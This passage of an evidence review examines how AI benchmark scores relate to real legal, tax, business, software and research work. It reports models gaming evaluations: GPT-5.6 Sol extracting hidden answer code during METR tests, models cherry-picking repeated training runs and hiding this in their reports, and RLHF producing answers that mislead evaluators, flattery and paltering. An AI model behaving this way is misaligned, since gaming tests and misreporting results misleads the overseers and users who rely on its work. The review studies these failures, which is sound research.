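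Neither leaderboard includes lawyers, so we can't tell from them how often a junior lawyer's first draft would meet all 60 criteria. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes an older study that had a control group of lawyers. It reports that four legal AI tools often did as well as the lawyers or better on seven kinds of task, such as extracting information from documents and answering questions about them. Those tasks were much shorter than Harvey's.

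*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen et al., 2026), Harvey's own analysis from May 2026, reports that agents that checked and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These were large differences, since the best model at the time passed 7.1% of tasks. But stronger models may simply check their work more often, so telling a weaker model to do so might not help as much.

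### Law students with AI tools

The best evidence on how AI changes people's legal work is a randomized trial first released as a working paper in 2025. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searches a collection of legal sources and then writes its answer from what it finds.

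Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that each of the 127 students did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The assignments included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

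Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the overall quality of four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) puts the gains at about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Neither tool helped with the only contract, a non-disclosure agreement. Students finished five of the six assignments faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. The published paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five assignments. Those figures presumably reflect quality as well as speed, because even a 37% cut in time raises output per hour by only 59%.

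Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments, but the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Accuracy improved most clearly when students with o1-preview analyzed a single document that the researchers had given them. The assignments done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while those done with Vincent AI contained three, about as many as those done without AI. If all the students finished their work, there were about 254 assignments per tool, so the rates are roughly four per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one per 100 with Vincent AI.

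An earlier trial was less encouraging about quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. More recently, Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a trial in which all participants used AI to revise a memo, which improved the weaker memos but made the stronger ones worse. Some of this may be chance, since unusually good and unusually bad first drafts both tend to be followed by more average ones. Schwarcz also pointed to fatigue and time pressure. Still, the students' gains may not carry over to experienced lawyers.

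### Invented citations

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side couldn't find them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Stanford HAI reported that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries in tests its researchers ran around that time.

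Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution to hallucinations. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* recounts how LexisNexis announced an AI research tool with "linked hallucination-free legal citations" and later removed the phrase from the post. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the leading commercial tools and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Retrieval had reduced hallucinations, but the vendors had overstated their claims. They have since changed their products, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

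In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies. Of the answers, 66% had problems, such as being incomplete or failing to deal with the finer points of a legal situation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on the same 100 or so legal drafting prompts. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step backward.

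That rate is per citation, while the Stanford rates are per answer. Eight models each answered 100 prompts, producing 800 drafts with an average of about ten citations. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of ten-citation drafts would contain at least one fake. The real share is probably lower, because fakes tend to cluster in certain drafts. Newer models also cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

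Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known record of its kind, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). The list has grown quickly. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. In about 60% of the US cases, the person responsible was representing themselves.

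These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because no court records how many filings people wrote with AI. The number of cases is incomplete too. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) points out that the list contains only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Even the counts of reported cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797.

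The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Models may have improved, lawyers may have started checking, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem.

The cases do show how checking fails. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

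### A correct answer without the deadline

Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, published *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, on October 27, 2026. It opens with Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. If Anna lived there continuously until the end of August 2024, her position depends on the closing date as follows.

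| Sale closes at the end of | Five-year period begins | Months lived there in that period | Meets the two-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 34 | Yes |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 31 | Yes |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | 24 | Just |
| October 2027 | October 2022 | 22 | No |

OpenAI's Astra correctly answered that both of Anna's dates met the requirement, but it left out that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If a buyer pulled out and the sale was delayed more than seven months after January, she could lose the exclusion. On a gain of $250,000 taxed at 15%, that would cost her $37,500.

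Claude Opus caught the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Astra missed it in all five, so asking Astra again would have reassured Anna without helping her. But in another assignment, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, without verifying it, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

The benchmark has 50 assignments with a median of 30 files each, including tax returns, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, the client assumes that the company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows them working in five states, which may create tax obligations in all of them. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 27 of 250 attempts (10.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 passed 24 (9.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 23 (9.2%). These differences are too small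 to rank the three models reliably.

The 95% threshold is more lenient than Harvey's rule because an answer that misses one of 20 criteria still passes, and in principle that criterion could be the deadline. Surge AI also sells training data and human experts' work to AI developers, and a benchmark that shows models failing at expert work is good advertising for both. But tax experts wrote and reviewed the assignments, and Surge AI has published the dataset, so other tax professionals can check whether the criteria are reasonable.

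Models do better when they are told what to look for. Artificial Analysis tests them with questions about figures in spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of these questions correctly on all five attempts. On GDPx's finance deals, where the agent has to work out what matters, nearly every model scored zero at launch.

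### Business decisions

EuroExec consists of 413 questions that 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote from cases they had worked on. Each describes a situation at a European company in about 200 words, with at least one complication, such as a German works council that has to be involved in a staffing decision. The models get no tools or files, so the questions test judgment rather than the ability to find information.

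Each question's author also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would contain. Two experts then graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including reasoning and clarity, and marked which checklist items it covered. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer's average grade is at least 3 and it covers at least 60% of the checklist. Grading took more than 4,000 hours.

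Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3% and Mistral Large 18.4%. The paper compares these scores with 92.4% for human experts, but the experts answered only 33 of the questions, and the models did worse on those than they did overall. The table shows the results on those 33.

| | Solved | Average grade (out of 5) | Checklist covered | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
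| Human experts | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |

Fable 5's answers read almost as well as the experts' and get a similar average grade, but they cover little more than half of the checklist and leave out much more than the experts' answers do.

The comparison favors the humans, though, because the experts who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and checklists and knew exactly what the graders would look for. An expert seeing a question for the first time would surely cover less than 94.9% of the checklist. EuroExec is also deliberately difficult, like GDP.pdf. The authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, covered no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average.

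In one example, the chief executive of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three growth plans. The model's memo recommends investing in automation in Germany and trying out 40 leased stores in Italy. It is fluent and works through the company's debt limit, but it doesn't mention the jobs that automation would eliminate or the political trouble that could follow, both of which the checklist requires.

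One grader gave the memo an average of 4.2 and the other 1.8, but they nearly agreed on the checklist, finding 2 and 1.5 of its 8 items. Their combined average of exactly 3 was high enough to pass, so the memo failed only because of what it left out. That is partly a problem with the checklist. Besides a warning about job cuts, it includes spending broken down by component and a comparison of labor costs with and without the expansion, and all of that won't fit in a one-page memo. But a chief executive would want the warning about job cuts even in a short memo.

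### Errors of omission

The deadline missing from Astra's advice to Anna, the unmentioned job cuts and many of the unmet criteria in Harvey's tasks are things the client needed but didn't know to ask for. Unlike a false statement, an omission such as a controlling case missing from a legal draft gives the reader nothing to look up. Anna could have checked every sentence of Astra's advice against the tax code and found each one true.

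Hallucination rates therefore measure only part of the risk. LAB-AA's check compares a draft with the client's files and can find a misquoted clause, but finding a missing clause takes a rubric written by someone who already knows it should be there. Court cases about invented citations also miss omissions, because a judge who can't find a cited decision may write an opinion about it, but an argument that a litigant never made usually leaves no record.

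Human reviewers also miss errors, and a model can sometimes help them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor had won by default. The defendant usually hasn't responded in these cases, so nobody points out defects in the claim. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers found that 4% of the judgments should not have been granted, for instance because the creditor had sued too late, and that another 10% should have been for a smaller amount.

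They then built an assistant that goes through the requirements one by one and quotes the passages in the file that support each conclusion. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. It helped most where reviewers had to search through many pages, cutting errors by up to 62%.

The assistant could look for omissions because California law lists what a creditor has to prove, but few clients have such a list. Anna's question named two dates, and only someone who already knew the two-year rule would have thought to ask about a third.

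## Do the scores carry over to software and research work?

A tax adviser has to know the rule to spot a missing deadline, but a programmer can check code by running it. Automatic tests show within seconds whether a program gives the right results, so researchers have measured models more thoroughly in software than in any other profession. AI research is almost as easy to check, because many of its experiments produce a number. Test scores should therefore be more likely to predict useful work in these two fields than elsewhere.

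### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon typically needs much less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

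METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes, and METR publishes this 80% horizon too.

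GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are uncertain as well. Counting only successful attempts leaves out people who would have needed longer, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires are like new employees or freelancers, who know much less about the task than someone who does such work every day.

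According to the blogger Dubach, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, and horizons have doubled about every 128 days since 2023. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. An agent that solved three of those five could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95% on tasks of that length.

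Cheating makes the newest values even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert lists the three possible results:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
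| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest is the most relevant to a user, who can't use a program that only looks finished. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but it probably cheats most on tasks it can't solve, so 71 hours is likely too high.

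By September, METR was using a handful of very hard tasks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five (METR, 2026), including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Horizons on real research tasks

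OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has comparable figures from the company's own work. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%.

Fitting METR's curve to these pairs, with each group placed at the middle of its range, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Even the October value is less than a fifth of what METR measured for a model released in February. Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI and METR count time. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could take one of METR's contractors a day. OpenAI's tasks are also messier than METR's, and success varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

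In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that METR's curve badly overstates what models can do at work, and that the gap is growing. On the crude fit above, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. Those two 80% values are little more than guesses because they are far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. Agents may be succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

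Epoch AI noted in February that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking than for software work. If that ratio still held, a 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of such work.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A proposed change to open-source code, called a patch, must satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it, as well as pass tests. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and didn't know which patches came from a model.

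The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

The adjustment relies on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The model in the example would score 62% instead of 50% if the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse than they are.

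Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem. Style alone doesn't explain the rejections, because even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still roughly half of the benchmark's.

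The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't have met the standard, and expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. But it also told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, which a real project would usually demand. Newer models may do better, though the study can't show by how much. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that evidence largely disappeared when it counted only the best models of their time.

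### Do developers work faster with AI?

A patch that needs fixing can still save time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI saves experienced open-source developers time on real tasks. Fortune reports that the 16 developers expected AI to speed them up. According to Dubach, they took 19% longer with AI on the 246 tasks but believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown surprised METR as well, because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR later suggested that the maintainers' verdicts make it a little less surprising, since developers may still have to repair code that passes the tests. The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects well. Such people have the least to gain from a model's general knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or people new to a project.

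METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Suppose that AI halves the working time of half of all developers and makes no difference to the rest. If the developers who benefit refuse to take part, the trial will find no effect, although the average saving across all developers is 25%.

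*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much, and nobody has measured the size of the effect reliably.

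Other evidence on the size of the benefit comes from people's opinions. The VibecodedThis article *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* cites a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's staff. These answers show how much people want the tools, but they may overstate the benefit, since the developers in the 2025 trial also felt faster while they were slower.

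A study could avoid the refusals by letting every developer use AI and randomly assigning an older or newer model to each task. This would measure how much the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much AI adds in total.

### Can models choose good experiments?

Writing code is only part of AI research. *TasteVal* measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when the problem is already set. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. Human experts worked with the same agent. Each participant could use up to 40 hours of one powerful graphics processor per task.

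The score compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 in October 2026, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an attempt by an expert $9,123, mostly in salary. The benchmark compares a model's average over six attempts per task with the best expert's, which makes the comparison strict in one respect.

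The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth has not accelerated. Most of the recent gain therefore comes from reaching an expert's result sooner rather than going far beyond it.

A model could beat the experts on these tasks and still be a weaker researcher, partly because the tasks supply a fast, accurate score for every attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the benchmark, withheld that score on four tasks, two older Claude models dropped to 49% and 40% of their usual results. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. If Opus 5.5 also lost half of its advantage, it would score about 1.1, roughly level with experts who still saw their scores.

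Models were also worse than experts at recognizing when a result was noise. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much the outcome varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

A search for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions found no new components. The experts' submissions didn't contain any either, so the tasks may not require invention.

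### Can models discover something new?

Epoch AI directly tested whether models can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to find a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent paper's technique, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

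GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gains. Newer models also fell short of the human technique, although their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published technique without mentioning it.

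GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's results vary randomly around zero, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports described the methods in detail but omitted that the methods had little effect or already existed. Readers could have learned this only by going through the logs, so Owen and Bye conclude that people need to check all of the models' research, which removes much of the benefit of using them.

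The test covers only one difficult discovery. Researchers publish the ideas that work, and most human teams given the same budget would probably not find anything as good either. The result is strong evidence that these models can't reliably produce such a discovery, but weaker evidence that they are worse at it than a typical researcher. The misleading claims are a problem regardless of how the models compare with researchers.

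*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from a Princeton-led group, reports similar results from a different kind of test. Agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the agents' work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments competently, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budgets unspent. Their automatic self-reviews found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

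The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults they listed, such as conclusions the experiments didn't support, don't depend on taste.

Models can still speed up research even if they can't do it alone. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. One of its main pieces of evidence is that the test scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. If scores improve faster than the usefulness of the work, as they may have in the maintainers' review, the estimate is too high for research as a whole.

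### Written tests and laboratory work

In biology, researchers have directly compared models' scores on written tests with how much the models help people do practical work. By 2025, models did very well on written questions about laboratory work, and in some tests they did better than trained scientists. The research group Active Site then ran a randomized trial in which about 150 people with little laboratory experience spent several weeks on practical biology tasks. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

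Only about one person in twenty completed the core tasks, with or without a model, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Those with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. Still, access to models with high written scores didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Practical work also depends on manual skill and on noticing mistakes, and a beginner who doesn't notice a mistake can't ask a model about it.

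## Why do people without expertise misjudge the models?

People who don't know a field may miss the errors in a model's answer, and they may be wrong about what the best current models can do. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A nurse who follows AI news may know that models outscore doctors on hard written cases and still not notice that an answer about her pension is wrong. An accountant who last tried a chatbot in 2023 would catch a bad tax answer at once, but may assume that models still can't work through a folder of spreadsheets.

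### Rating answers from doctors, lawyers and models

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, with one answer to each, and imagined that they were the patient. They didn't know who had written the answers.

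| Answer written by | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The readers had some ability to judge quality, since they scored accurate answers a little higher than inaccurate ones in every column. But they accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted, about the same share as they accepted from real doctors. In a separate experiment, people guessing whether a doctor or a model had written an answer were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

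The 87% probably overstates how badly the public judged the answers. An answer counted as low accuracy if three of the four physicians thought it was only "maybe" accurate, so the group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the model's answers and the doctors'. The first group may therefore have marked down some sound answers because a model wrote them.

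Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar test with legal advice. GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK, and 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave the model's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference, but smaller (7.08 against 6.82). When the researchers named the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because the lawyers' ratings rose. A third group of 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart only slightly better than chance.

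The gap between the model and the lawyers is small. It is more worrying that people were willing to act on nearly everything, since no average fell below 6.7 out of 9.

Nobody graded the advice for accuracy, so the study can't show that the preference was a mistake. One of its examples shows what a reader would have needed to know to judge the advice. A homeowner wrote that the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited two Acts of Parliament and advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that, unless the house is listed or in a protected area, a fence doesn't need planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which concern its height and not its material or color. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up the metal fence unnecessarily.

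### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Good writing about a subject is a fair sign that a person knows it, since people who write clear legal prose, for example, have usually studied law. It is not a sign of knowledge in models, which can write well about anything. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), written at a company that builds evaluation systems from expert judgment, draws on research about expertise to explain how readers differ. A novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence.

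GPT-4o's legal advice was shorter than the lawyers' but scored as harder to read on a standard formula, so ease of reading can't explain why people preferred it. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality.

People without background knowledge also miss many errors. One HealthTap patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That answer sounds careful, and only someone who knows where the air comes from can tell that it is bad advice. Omissions, such as the deadline missing from Anna's tax advice, are even harder to notice.

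Training may make the models easier to misjudge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the model gets the same reward for either.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about the texts, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

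| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from votes on a public chatbot website | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the second row, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. Before training, the models often contradicted themselves when they defended a wrong answer. Afterwards they kept their arguments consistent and invented quotations full of statistics. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

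The result is less general than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the texts so short that at least 86% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that it never gave the reward model the texts. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, only to sound right. When they switched to a newer model and supplied the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they re-ran. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on approval can reward misleading people.

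Given this critique, the study is better evidence of what happens when the people approving answers cannot check the facts, as when a layperson rates legal advice. It is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different set-up. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating from evaluators, but in tests set in a marketplace the model also made more unverified claims and did more paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

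Raters also prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of Anthropic's rating data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become extremely flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Flattery does the most damage to people who start from a false belief, and in any technical field those are mostly the people who know least about it.

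Checking an answer also takes time. The texts in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take most adults around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had only three minutes and used all of it, so laziness can't explain their mistakes.

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the model whether it is sure. MIT Sloan describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts by consultants, many of them attempts to test a model's suggestions. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model first produced more statistics in favor of it, and if the consultant persisted, it used more emotional language. Other studies have found models abandoning their position as soon as a user argues. A user who doesn't know the subject can't tell from either reaction whether the first answer was right.

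### Tasks that look alike

Knowledge of the field isn't always enough to judge models, because their abilities are uneven. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks for developing and marketing a new shoe, such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, finished 12% more tasks and earned grades more than 30% higher on average. The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended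 to get it wrong.

| Condition | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The researchers had picked a case on which GPT-4 would fail without guidance, so the drop doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But these consultants worked for an elite firm, on the kind of problem it uses to select applicants, and many of them trusted a wrong answer. The introduction to prompting slightly improved the work on the shoe. On the brand problem, the consultants who had it did worse than those with GPT-4 alone, although that difference could be due to chance. The introduction evidently didn't teach them when to doubt the model.

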